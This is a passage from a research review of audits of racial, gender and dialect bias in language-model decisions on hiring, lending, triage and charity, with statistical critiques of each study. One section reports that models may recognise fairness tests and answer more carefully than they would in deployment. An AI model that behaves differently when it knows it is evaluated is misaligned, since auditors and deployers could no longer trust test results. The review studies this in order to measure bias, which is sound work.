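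A name can also be too weak a signal of race. If a model doesn't associate "Reed" with any race, equal scores show little about how it would treat an applicant whose race was clear from a photograph.

### Favour in some audits, penalties in others

Name audits of language models have reached opposite conclusions. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* summarises a hiring study by Gaebler and colleagues that tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The researchers changed only names and pronouns in CVs and interview transcripts. Women and racial minorities got slightly higher ratings than White men, often by a few percentage points. The gap remained when the researchers altered the prompt, described the school district as mostly White instead of diverse, or left out the transcripts. The initiative takes this as a sign that the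 gap comes from the models' training rather than a particular prompt.

Anthropic's test of Claude 2.0 on loans, visas and job offers found that the model favoured women and minorities, but Salinas and colleagues found penalties for both groups in an overlapping set of models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists six audits that showed the model one person at a time and found a clear direction of bias. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, and four found that models penalised them.

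The age of the models may explain part of the disagreement. Three of the four audits that found penalties relied on GPT-3.5 or other models of its time, and Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2026 study in which the direction reverses between older and newer models. But Claude 2.0 dates from the same period and showed the opposite pattern. Audits that name the same model may also have tested different versions of it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated an audit of start-up funding decisions three times over 13 months, and one model showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later under the same identifier.

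The results may also depend on the task. Lukk describes a 2024 study by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred female names when choosing among candidates but gave women lower salaries when considering one person at a time. Rozado (2026) similarly reports that models chose CVs with female names more often when comparing a man and a woman, but rated men's and women's CVs almost equally when they saw only one.

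Some headline gaps between demographic groups also reflect differences in qualifications. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* compares eight groups defined by sex, race and education. Black women with degrees scored about 3 to 4 points out of 100 higher than White men without degrees in credit, hiring and housing. Part of that gap presumably comes from the degree, so the full gap overstates the effect of race and sex.

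### Charity appeals, rated and ranked

Lukk tested whether differences in task could explain the conflicting results. The test used 14 models and 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, written from hand-written templates with names that signalled sex and one of four racial groups. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

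| Compared with White claimants | Rating, in points | Ranking, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No significant difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044, not significant |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

Asian claimants therefore had an advantage in one format and a disadvantage in the other. This is the only statistically clear reversal in the table, and it is small. A loss of 0.067 places equals dropping one place in one of every 15 rankings.

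Lukk argues that such differences between formats can explain why earlier audits contradict each other. That can't be the reason the six audits described above disagree, because their favourable and unfavourable results both came from prompts that each described one person.

When the appeals in a prompt differed only in the claimants' names, the typical model divided the money equally every time. Lukk also wrote disguised prompts, in which each claimant had a different story, and balanced them so that each group appeared with each story equally often. With these prompts, the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121 (an equal share for four people is $2,500). Lukk concludes that prompts that obviously compare names understate the disparities that models produce in realistic settings.

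The increase is weaker evidence than it appears. Lukk took the absolute size of each model's gap before averaging, so random variation raises the average instead of cancelling out. Prompts with different stories leave more room for random variation than prompts in which everyone gets $2,500, so the average gap could have grown even if the names had no effect. A placebo test, such as disguised prompts with names from only one group, could have measured this.

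The cause of the hardship affected the amount more than the name did. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those who had brought it on themselves.

### Five models in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They took 12 CVs, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, and paired each with 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered a total of 40,726 requests across this test and several follow-up experiments.

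The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked sets of four. In the disguised sets, the four applications differed in quality and the names rotated among them, as in this simplified plan:

| Set | Strongest CV | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White name | Black name | Hispanic name | Asian name |
| 2 | Black name | White name | Asian name | Hispanic name |
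| 3 | Hispanic name | Asian name | White name | Black name |
| 4 | Asian name | Hispanic name | Black name | White name |

No single set looks like a test of race, but across the four sets each CV is paired once with every group. If one group ranks lower on average, the quality of the CVs can't be the reason. The real design also rotated the order of the applications, and a placebo version used names from only one group.

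Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons: three areas, three formats, and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women against men). None was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the results for Black names compared with White ones were:

| Format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
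| Yes-or-no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Disguised ranking | +0.03 places | −0.15 to +0.20 |

The gap in yes-or-no decisions is about one in 600. Having the models return their answers as function calls instead of text made no detectable difference either.

The ratings lean slightly towards Black applicants. In lending, the difference was +0.045 points, and chance would produce one that large only about once in 400 tests. This does not pass the correction for 36 comparisons, which requires a lone result to be rarer than one in 720. Both differences are in the same direction as those found by Lukk and by Gaebler and colleagues, so a small real advantage is more plausible than none. It would amount to raising about one application in 21 by a single point.

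The hiring advantage may also depend on whether a model reasons before answering. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two of the models do so, the advantage fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, although the two estimates' margins of error overlap.

The study has two weaknesses that more requests would not fix. First, twelve applications per area is a small sample, and because the models ran at temperature zero, most applications would probably get the same answer on every run. A slight preference would then appear only in applications close to the line between two answers, and there may have been few of those. Second, the primary test was whether the Black–White difference in hiring reverses between rating and ranking, although Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants.

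An average near zero can hide large effects on particular applications. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested 80 versions of each CV with Indian names and found no significant link between the type of surname and the scores, but some individual scores differed sharply.

### What the null result rules out

Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests, as Young and Matthews did for pain ratings, and set the margins at the sizes Lukk had published: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. For an estimated difference $\hat g$ with standard error $SE$ and margin $m$, the test is passed if

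$$|\hat g| + 1.645 \times SE < m.$$

The left side is the largest difference, in either direction, that is consistent with the data at the test's 5% error level. If $1.645 \times SE$ exceeds the margin, the test can't succeed even if the estimate is exactly zero.

| Ranking test | Standard error, in places | 1.645 × standard error | Able to exclude 0.067 places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, original sample | 0.090 | 0.148 | No |
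| Hiring, enlarged sample | 0.027 | 0.044 | Yes |
| Lending | 0.047 | 0.077 | No |
| Triage | 0.083 | 0.137 | No |

In the enlarged hiring sample, the estimate was +0.008 places, and the data are consistent with a difference of at most 0.052, which rules out a penalty of 0.067. The study could have missed a penalty of that size in lending and triage. For ratings, the data rule out Lukk's advantage of 0.090 points in all three areas, though only narrowly in hiring, where the limit is 0.084.

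Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they enlarged the hiring sample after seeing the first result. Their test compares Black and White names, whereas Lukk's figure of 0.067 places is for Asian names. Their results therefore rule out a penalty of that size for Black applicants in hiring, but do not directly address the reversal that Lukk found.

They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check that their analysis could recover them. This is a useful precaution because, as *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) points out, audits of CV screening rarely confirm that their method can detect bias. The analysis estimated planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with margins of error that included zero. The controls therefore validate the analysis only for effects larger than the ones in dispute. They also don't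 test whether the models associate the names with a race.

Finally, Vohra and Ravikiran tested the five models on Lukk's original charity requests. The ratings again favoured Black claimants and the rankings again put Asian claimants lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. They suggest that something about the charity materials produces the reversal. Their rankings also allowed ties, while earlier audits forced a strict order, so the forced order could explain part of the reversal.

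### When a model recognises the test

If a model recognises a fairness test, it may answer more carefully than it would in deployment, which could make the deployed system look fairer than it is. To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran opened a new session with each model, showed it a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. They asked once with a list of possible answers and once without.

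| What the request contained | Called a fairness test, with a list of answers | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| One application under names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| One application in four versions, with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Four different applications, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Four different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
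| A single application | 50% | 0% |

The list prompted many of the answers. When given the list, models labeled 74% of the placebo sets as fairness tests, although those sets contained no comparison between groups. Open-ended answers are better evidence that the disguise worked, but a model may detect a possible test without mentioning it.

Models ranked all four candidates equal in every set that repeated one application under different names, but in none of the disguised sets. Lukk saw the same pattern when models divided money, and suggests that they may detect the audit and give the socially desirable answer. Lukk's evidence is that models rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed in the cause of the hardship, but that difference is itself a reason to give people different amounts.

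Vohra and Ravikiran's control is better because a hobby is as irrelevant to the decision as a name. The models gave equal ranks in all of the control sets too, so the ties are not specific to race. The models may have tied the applications because they recognised a test, or because the four applications were nearly identical and equal ranks were correct. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every set with identical content was also easy to recognise as a test.

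For the hospital group, a tie between Thomas's and Laura's copies of one CV in a single prompt is therefore almost no evidence of fairness. Real applicants have different CVs, and a disguised ranking tests whether a preference affects how the model weighs them against each other. Scoring the two copies in separate requests also avoids the obvious comparison.

### The order of the candidates

In the disguised rankings, the candidate who appeared first gained 0.11 places on average. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the same rankings. The data don't establish that the effect of order is larger, because the gap between the two is within the margin of error.

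The order of the CVs in a prompt can produce a false finding of bias if the tester puts one group first more often. Suppose a model must choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's but otherwise identical, and always picks the first. If the man's CV always comes first, the model picks it every time, which looks like extreme sex discrimination. If the tester reverses the order in half of the prompts, the model picks each CV half the time. *Beyond the Name* (2026), an audit of CVs without names, reports that pairwise results are highly sensitive to order and to whether the model has to choose.

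Allowing ties doesn't solve the whole problem. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that models do not reliably abstain when ranking equally qualified candidates. Equally qualified candidates can have very different CVs, which give a model more to choose between than four copies of one text.

In a deployed system, the effect of order can cause discrimination. If the hospital group sent applicants to the model in alphabetical order, people whose surnames begin with early letters would benefit, and such surnames are more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Shuffling the order would make the advantage unrelated to surname.

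### A wording effect that disappeared

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested two paraphrases of their hiring instructions. In one version, the rating prompt replaced "Rate its priority on a scale of 1 (lowest priority) to 5" with an instruction to review the application and "score its priority". With that version, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43, a raw difference of −0.32 standard deviations. With the original wording, applications with Black names had a slight advantage.

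The two groups had not received the same applications because the schedule for the paraphrases was faulty. A similar fault arises if a tester goes through 12 CVs in the same order each round and assigns names in the repeating order White, Black, Hispanic, Asian. Because 12 is a multiple of four, the first CV gets a White name in every round. If that CV is strong, White names will seem to earn higher scores.

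Under the original instruction, those same applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39, so the gap was 0.43 points before the rewording and 0.42 after it. In the statistical model that compared both groups on shared applications, the effect on the racial gap was −0.01 for the new wording and −0.02 for the other paraphrase. When the test was repeated with evenly distributed names, the effects were +0.01 and −0.01.

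This is good evidence that these paraphrases don't have a large effect. But the margins of error extend to about 0.07 in either direction, more than the rating advantage for Black names in hiring, so a paraphrase could have erased or doubled that advantage without the test detecting it. Both versions also kept the word "priority" and the scale from 1 to 5, so they are milder changes than a personnel department might make.

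### Ratings near the end of the scale

Rating scales have a top and a bottom, which can distort a comparison between groups or wordings. If $Y^*$ is the score a model would give without limits, a scale from 1 to 5 records

$$Y = \min(5, \max(1, Y^*)).$$

Suppose $Y^*$ is 4.4 for Thomas and 4.0 for Laura, and a more generous instruction raises both by one point. Both now get a 5, so the gap of 0.4 disappears from the ratings even though $Y^*$ is still higher for Thomas.

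The scale's upper limit of 5 can also create a gap in average scores. Suppose Thomas would always get a 5, while an applicant with a less familiar name would get 4 half the time and 6 half the time. Their averages would be equal without the limit, but the scale turns each 6 into a 5, so the second applicant averages 4.5. With a cut-off of 4, both would still be interviewed every time.

Differences in quality between groups' applications also distort the results. Suppose the maximum score is 5, one group's CVs get 4 and 5, and another's get 3 and 4. If a generous instruction raises every score by a point, up to that maximum, the first group's average rises from 4.5 to 5.0 and the second's from 3.5 to 4.5. The instruction seems to favour the second group by half a point, although it treats every CV alike.

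Hole and Ratcliffe (2025) address a related problem with surveys in *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data* by estimating changes in the probability of each answer instead of a change in the average. The hospital group can do the same by reporting the share of each group that gets each score, especially the share that reaches 4. Yes-or-no decisions have limits too, since most models in *Beyond the Name* shortlisted every candidate, which left no difference between groups to measure.

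A tester can also check whether an effect persists away from the end of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this when studying how earlier scores influence models that grade text. Grades fell by an average of 0.227 points even in cases away from the top of the scale, so the upper limit could not fully explain the drop. The study did not involve demographic groups, but the same check would work for a gap between Thomas's and Laura's scores.

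### Names compared with credentials and framing

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared demographic changes with other changes they considered irrelevant to a decision. Their framework, ICE-GUARD, covers 11 models and ten areas, including hiring, lending and criminal sentencing.

| Change | Example | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | "James Smith" becomes "Jamal Washington" | 2.2% |
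| Authority | A Harvard study becomes a community college study | 5.8% |
| Framing | "95% survived" becomes "5% died" | 5.0% |
| Baseline | A change of punctuation or one synonym | About 5% |

Demographic changes flipped at most 4.7% of decisions in any of the ten areas. In finance, authority changes flipped 22.6% of decisions and framing changes flipped 20.4%, each measured on about 110 pairs. Restating a fact in negative terms can therefore affect a decision far more than changing a name, at least in investment recommendations. It is debatable whether the source of a study is irrelevant.

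The baseline supports the view that name effects are small, but a single 5% figure for all 11 models is too coarse to rule out bias in a particular model. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped no decisions after demographic changes and only 2% after each of the other changes. If an equally steady model flipped 4% of its decisions after a change of name, it would fall below the baseline even though it clearly reacted to names. Even a flip rate of 2.2% would change 44 decisions among the hospital group's 2,000 applicants, possibly most of them against one demographic group.

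Basu and Chakraborty also tested a remedy in which the model only extracts facts from the text and a program with fixed rules makes the decision. This lowered flip rates in seven of nine models, and in hiring it eliminated flips. For GPT-5.2, however, the overall rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted facts inconsistently. Fixed rules could still mark applicants down for career gaps and so reject more women.

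## Grammar, dialect and style as signs of a person's group

People write differently depending on their region, age, class and first language, so a CV can still hint at the applicant's group after the name is deleted. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Bassignana and colleagues that found systematic differences in how people of different socioeconomic status write to language models. A change of wording therefore isn't always noise that a tester should average away. If a model gives lower scores to a phrasing that one group uses more often, that group gets lower scores, even if the prompt doesn't name the group.

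The size of the effect depends on how much the model dislikes the phrasing and how unevenly groups use it. Let $q_a(s)$ be the share of group $a$ that writes in style $s$, and $m(s)$ the average score for otherwise identical applications in that style. The gap that style alone produces is

$$\sum_s \left[q_a(s)-q_b(s)\right]m(s).$$

Suppose 60% of the hospital group's applicants who learned English as adults leave out some articles in their covering letters ("I managed payroll for large company"), compared with 10% of the other applicants. If letters average 4.0 with all their articles and 3.4 with some missing, those who learned English as adults score 0.3 points lower on average than the others. Swapping "Thomas" for "Minh" in a letter written in standard English can't reveal this gap, because both copies contain all the articles.

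A rewording is neutral if the groups being compared use both versions equally often, and group-linked otherwise. Testers can't tell which from the edit alone, so they have to look at how applicants write. A penalty for a group-linked style may still be justified. For example, a hospital can reasonably care how well a press officer writes, but it has less reason to care about a payroll clerk's mistakes with "a" and "the".

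### The matched-guise experiment

Sociolinguists have long used the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique to text, using 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

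They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model considered words like "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. For a word $x$, a prompt $v$ and $n$ pairs of texts, the association with the dialect is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid v(t_a^i))}{P(x\mid v(t_s^i))},$$

where $t_a^i$ is the African American English version and $t_s^i$ the standard one. A positive value means that the model links the word more strongly to the dialect. The prompts never mention race.

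The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. For GPT-2 and two other early models, the five adjectives most strongly tied to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". When the prompt named African Americans openly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". Training with human feedback seems to have widened the gap between explicit and covert prejudice. On a scale from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive), the rating of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The rating for speakers of the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that chance could explain.

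Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to decide imaginary trials in which the defendant's text was the only evidence. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

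We can infer little about real courts from these percentages. Half of the test conditions behind the conviction figure used GPT-2, a model from 2019. The percentages also combine the translated pairs with a second set of unrelated tweets, which differ in topic as well as grammar, although the two sets gave broadly consistent results. There is stronger evidence that the models react to this dialect in particular. A general bias against dialects, which the researchers tested for using Appalachian English and others, could not adequately explain the stereotypes, and neither could a bias against garbled text.

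### Tests on newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ran a names test and a dialect test on the same 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, by asking them yes-or-no questions about short texts. Replacing a White name with a Black one raised the share of "yes" answers on whether the person was hireable by an average of 3.1 percentage points, with an increase in all 19 models. Replacing standard English with African American English lowered that share by 30.5 points, with a decrease in all 19. An audit of hireability that varied only names would therefore have found a small advantage for Black applicants and missed a dialect penalty about ten times as large.

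The true ratio is probably smaller. The names appeared in biographical sketches and the dialect in self-introductions, so the two tests differ in more than the cue. The hireability result for dialect comes from 15 pairs of texts, which Törnberg created by systematically applying features such as "ain't" and double negatives. Few people would use so many of these features when introducing themselves to an employer, and Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of dialect features produces stronger stereotypes. The direction of the effect is still hard to dismiss, because 14 of the 19 models showed a significant penalty even with so few texts.

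Regional dialects produce similar results. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, showed ten models a passage in one of seven dialects, such as Bavarian, next to the same passage in standard German. The models had to recommend, for example, which writer should visit a career-fair stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers. GPT-5 Mini followed the stereotype in about 19 of 20 of these education-related choices, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 means that every choice follows it. The format forces the model to send the two writers to different stalls, so a slight preference can look like a nearly absolute one.

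Bui and colleagues also checked whether the models merely treat dialect as bad spelling. They corrupted about half the words in the standard passages, then compared the effects of dialect and corruption in a separate task where the models assigned adjectives to the writers. The models gave more stereotyped answers for dialect than for corrupted text on every trait except friendliness.

As with names, the task affects the result. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models score each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They report the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. When the models scored each tweet alone, this figure was 0.59 to 0.69 for how articulate the tweet was, in favour of standard English, and below 0.2 for determination.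 When both tweets were in one prompt, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by an average of 52%. Some other versions of Llama did not show the same increase, so side-by-side prompts don't always make the bias worse. Paid workers translated the tweets into standard English, and they may have tidied the writing in ways unrelated to dialect.

Bui and colleagues found that labelling a writer as a dialect user usually produced more bias than showing the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their models in side-by-side prompts, though the label reduced the bias of two models that scored tweets one at a time. Both teams present the greater bias from labels as contradicting the 2024 study, but that study's explicit condition named a race, while these labels name a dialect. Developers may well have trained models to avoid negative statements about African Americans without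 doing the same for labels such as "writes in Bavarian". If so, all three findings can be true.

Covert dialect bias has therefore persisted across several generations of models. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so the studies do not show how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

### When a model imitates a group

Collecting real text from each group is slow, so some testers ask a language model to write it. *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025) includes an income experiment whose prompts ask whether a person described in a standard dataset earns more than $50,000 a year. Llama 2 13B, instructed to keep the meaning the same, rewrote each question as if a White woman, a White man, a Black woman or a Black man were asking it. A second model, OpenThinker2-7B, then answered. The rewrites change who is asking but not who is described, so the correct answer stays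 the same.

The study measures variation within each group by the conditional entropy $H(\hat Y\mid X,t,g)$, where $X$ is the phrasing, $t$ the task, $g$ the group and $\hat Y$ the answer. It measures differences between groups by a distance between two groups' distributions of answers, $d\big(P(\hat Y\mid t,g),P(\hat Y\mid t,g')\big)$.

| Style of the question | Accuracy | Within-group variation |
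|---|---|---|
| White woman | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| White man | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Black woman | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Black man | 0.75 | 0.09 |

The imitations of Black women got the least accurate and most variable answers, but those of Black men got the most accurate, so the table doesn't show a general penalty for questions in a "Black" style.

The within-group measure also has a flaw. Entropy given $X$ is the uncertainty that remains once the exact phrasing is fixed, which is sampling noise. Suppose a model always answers "more than $50,000" to half of a group's phrasings and "less" to the other half. The answer then depends entirely on the wording, yet the measure is zero. The variation due to phrasing is the mutual information

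$$I(X;\hat Y\mid t,g)=H(\hat Y\mid t,g)-H(\hat Y\mid X,t,g),$$

which is 1 bit in this example.

Zhong and colleagues also used the text-continuation benchmark BOLD and found distances between groups of up to 0.28. After what they call neutralisation, the largest distance was 0.22. Their appendix describes this step as asking for a rewrite "as if it was asked by another person" instead of by a member of a named group. If so, the groups' prompts no longer differed in style, and the remaining 0.22 is roughly what rewriting and randomness produce by themselves. Rewriting and randomness could then also account for most of the original 0.28.

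The printed example of an imitation is imprecise and also omits facts the model needs. The question supposedly asked by a Black woman opens with "Hey girl", contains the word "edumacation", and ends with an apology from Llama for declining to use stereotyped language. It leaves out the age, occupation and education of the person whose income the model has to predict, while the version in the style of a White man keeps all the personal details. The paper attributes the wrong answer to style, with "all facts held constant", but the model that gave that answer did not have those details.

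Better models would avoid such accidents, but they can still misrepresent a dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tended to underuse the dialect's grammatical features, include stereotyped content and write in a more positive tone than people do. Too little dialect grammar can weaken a test's result, while stereotyped content can inflate it by giving the tested model something other than grammar to react to. Chataigner and colleagues' annotators also rejected many model-written dialect paraphrases.

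Model-written imitations are acceptable as drafts, but results based on unchecked ones may only show how one model responds to another's stereotypes. It is safer to start from real text and have speakers of both varieties write the matching version in the other variety. The hospital group has thousands of past covering letters it could use for this.

### Pronouns and grammatical person

Some small grammatical changes have large effects even though they aren't part of any group's style. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) used 27 versions of each of 550 sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". The versions varied in person ("I", "you", "they"), number and gender, and nine models labelled all 14,850 sentences fair or unfair.

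The study reports "label flips" for each model, meaning the share of a sentence's versions that the model labelled wrongly. For Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, the typical share was near zero for fair sentences but much higher for unfair ones. Grok 4 Fast was more balanced, and Llama 3.2 3B made the most errors on fair sentences. These shares are error rates, so unlike flip rates in a paired test, they don't show how often a model's answer changes between versions. A model that calls everything fair would have no errors on fair sentences and 100% on unfair ones without ever changing its answer.

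The share of "fair" labels for each version is more informative. All nine models labeled sentences about "he", "she" or "they" fair more often than sentences addressed to "you", and for Llama 3.2 3B the difference was 36 percentage points. GPT-4o mini also labeled sentences about non-binary people fair more often than sentences about men (by 9.8 points) or women (by 5.2 points). Part of this difference may come from the phrase used to state gender, because adding "as a man" to a claim about deserving a raise suggests that being a man is one of the reasons.

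The effect of grammatical person can create a difference between groups when a deployer scores texts from different sources. Suppose the hospital group scores most applicants on letters that say "I ran the payroll", but scores those who come through a recruitment agency on profiles that say "she ran the payroll". If the agency supplies mostly women, the effect of grammatical person on the scores becomes a difference between the sexes. This would not happen at an employer that received only letters.

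### How a model answers its user

The tests described so far mostly concern a model's judgments about somebody. Signs of a person's group can also appear when that person is the user, for example when an applicant asks the hospital group's chatbot how to negotiate a salary. Abeliuk and colleagues call testing for this situated interaction auditing. The tester keeps the request the same, varies the signs of who is asking, and compares the replies. The signs can be a name, a writing style or an explicit statement such as "I go to church".

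When a name or statement signals a person's group, the tester can keep the request identical word for word. Style is part of the wording, so requests in different styles can match only in meaning, and the tester has to accept some risk that the meaning shifts too. Replies to a user rarely contain a decision that could flip, so the framework compares their vocabulary, tone, the information they cover, the facts they state and any figures they recommend, such as a salary.

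The paper's own experiment tested only names. Three models received Spanish requests for advice in nine areas, each opening with a Chilean name that signalled sex and, in one condition, social status. Overall differences were small and mostly not significant. In advice about employment, GPT-4o mini was more positive towards users with high-status names, by about half a standard deviation, while Qwen-2.5 was more positive towards those with low-status names. The newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers did not correct for the number of areas, models and measures they compared, so the employment results are tentative and worth testing further.

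Abeliuk and colleagues review other studies that give evidence on style. In one, Kearney and colleagues found that linguistic markers of a user's group change the facts that models state. In another, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models struggle to infer users' backgrounds from the implicit cues in realistic conversations. A test with one strongly marked message may therefore overstate the effect on ordinary users.

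### Testing neutral and group-linked rewordings separately

A paraphrase baseline can hide discrimination if the tester ignores who writes in which style. Suppose the hospital group takes 200 CVs in standard English and makes two new versions of each, one with neutral rewording and one with features of African American English.

| Set | "I have been running payroll since 2019" becomes | Flipped decisions | Interviews lost | Interviews gained |
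|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "I have been handling payroll since 2019" | 12 (6%) | 6 | 6 |
| Group-linked | "I been running payroll since 2019" | 36 (18%) | 33 | 3 |

If the tester treats both sets as harmless paraphrases, the baseline is 48 flips in 400 pairs, or 12%. The swap from Thomas to Laura also flipped 12% of decisions, so it seems to have no more effect than rewording. But it flipped twice as many decisions as the neutral set alone. Pooling the sets also counts the 33 lost interviews as background noise, although nearly all of them would fall on people who write in the dialect.

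A baseline written entirely in standard English avoids the first error but leaves the dialect untested. The tester therefore needs both a neutral set, which serves as the paraphrase baseline, and a group-linked set. For the group-linked set, the tester should count interviews lost and gained, as in McNemar's test, and test whether the difference between the two counts is zero. The tester should not subtract the neutral flip rate, because losses that all fall on one group don't become fair when other edits cause flips in both directions. The same caution applies to MedPerturb, where patients' hesitant style mostly changed the answers no more than a matched paraphrase did. If one group of patients writes hesitantly more often, that comparison can't show whether the group gets worse advice.

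Swapping names within each set can also show whether a model penalises the dialect more under one name than another. A third set with random typing errors, like the corrupted German passages, helps to identify the cause. If typing errors reduce the number of interviews as much as the dialect does, the model probably penalises non-standard text in general. That weakens a claim of disparate treatment but doesn't answer one of disparate impact, because applicants who write in the dialect still lose interviews.

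## How to sample wordings and what a statistical certificate guarantees

The wording of the hospital group's instruction can vary, just as its CVs can. The personnel department could ask for a rating in hundreds of acceptable ways, and a tester has time for only some of them. Pollsters can't question every voter, so they question a random sample and report a margin of error for the whole electorate. A deployer can likewise treat its test wordings as a sample of all the wordings it might use, and the measured gap as an estimate of the average gap over that population.

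### What counts as an acceptable wording

*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two meanings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's own questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions, and estimates of it need a wider margin of error because a different selection of questions would have produced a different score. The full study, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), covers questions that have a right answer, but the distinction applies equally to wordings and demographic gaps.

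Generalizability theory, a statistical method long used in educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each condition that could have been different, such as the prompt, the model or the run. These conditions are called facets of the measurement.

The tester first has to decide which test conditions are acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on grading language learners with language models, points out that a paraphrase that adds a criterion no longer measures the same thing. "How suitable is this applicant?" can replace "Rate this candidate's suitability", but "How suitable and committed is this applicant?" can't, because a model might count a career gap as a lack of commitment.

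Kishore would vary the output format along with the wording, while *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) keeps the answer format fixed. Layout changes moved BBQ scores more than rewording did, so it is safer to treat format as a separate facet. Otherwise, a large effect of format will look like sensitivity to wording.

### More wordings or more repeats

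Suppose that one run of the hospital group's test scores every CV once as Thomas and once as Laura, and that the result is the gap between their interview rates in percentage points. Let $\sigma_w$ be the standard deviation of the gap from one wording to another, and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation from one run to another under the same wording. If the tester picks $W$ wordings at random and runs each one $R$ times, the standard error of the average gap is

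$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{WR}}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average over all wordings. The table uses invented values of 10 points for $\sigma_w$ and 2 points for $\sigma_r$.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |
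| 20 | 1 | 20 | 2.3 |

Repeating one wording reduces only the second term, so even 100 runs leave an error of 10 points. Running five wordings once each cuts that error by more than half. For a fixed total number of runs, the second term is the same however the tester divides them, so trying a new wording is never worse than repeating an old one. Testers still need repeats to find out how much of the variation between wordings is sampling noise.

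The hospital group does not need to know $\sigma_w$ or $\sigma_r$ in advance. It can run 20 wordings once each and divide the standard deviation of the 20 gaps by $\sqrt{20}$ to get the standard error of the average gap. With fewer wordings, the estimated standard deviation becomes very rough. If five wordings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 29, assuming the gaps follow a bell curve. With 20 wordings, the range narrows to about 8 to 15.

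Changes that affect Thomas and Laura equally don't count towards $\sigma_w$, because they leave the gap unchanged. Published figures on how much rewording changes a model's accuracy therefore can't replace measuring the gap itself.

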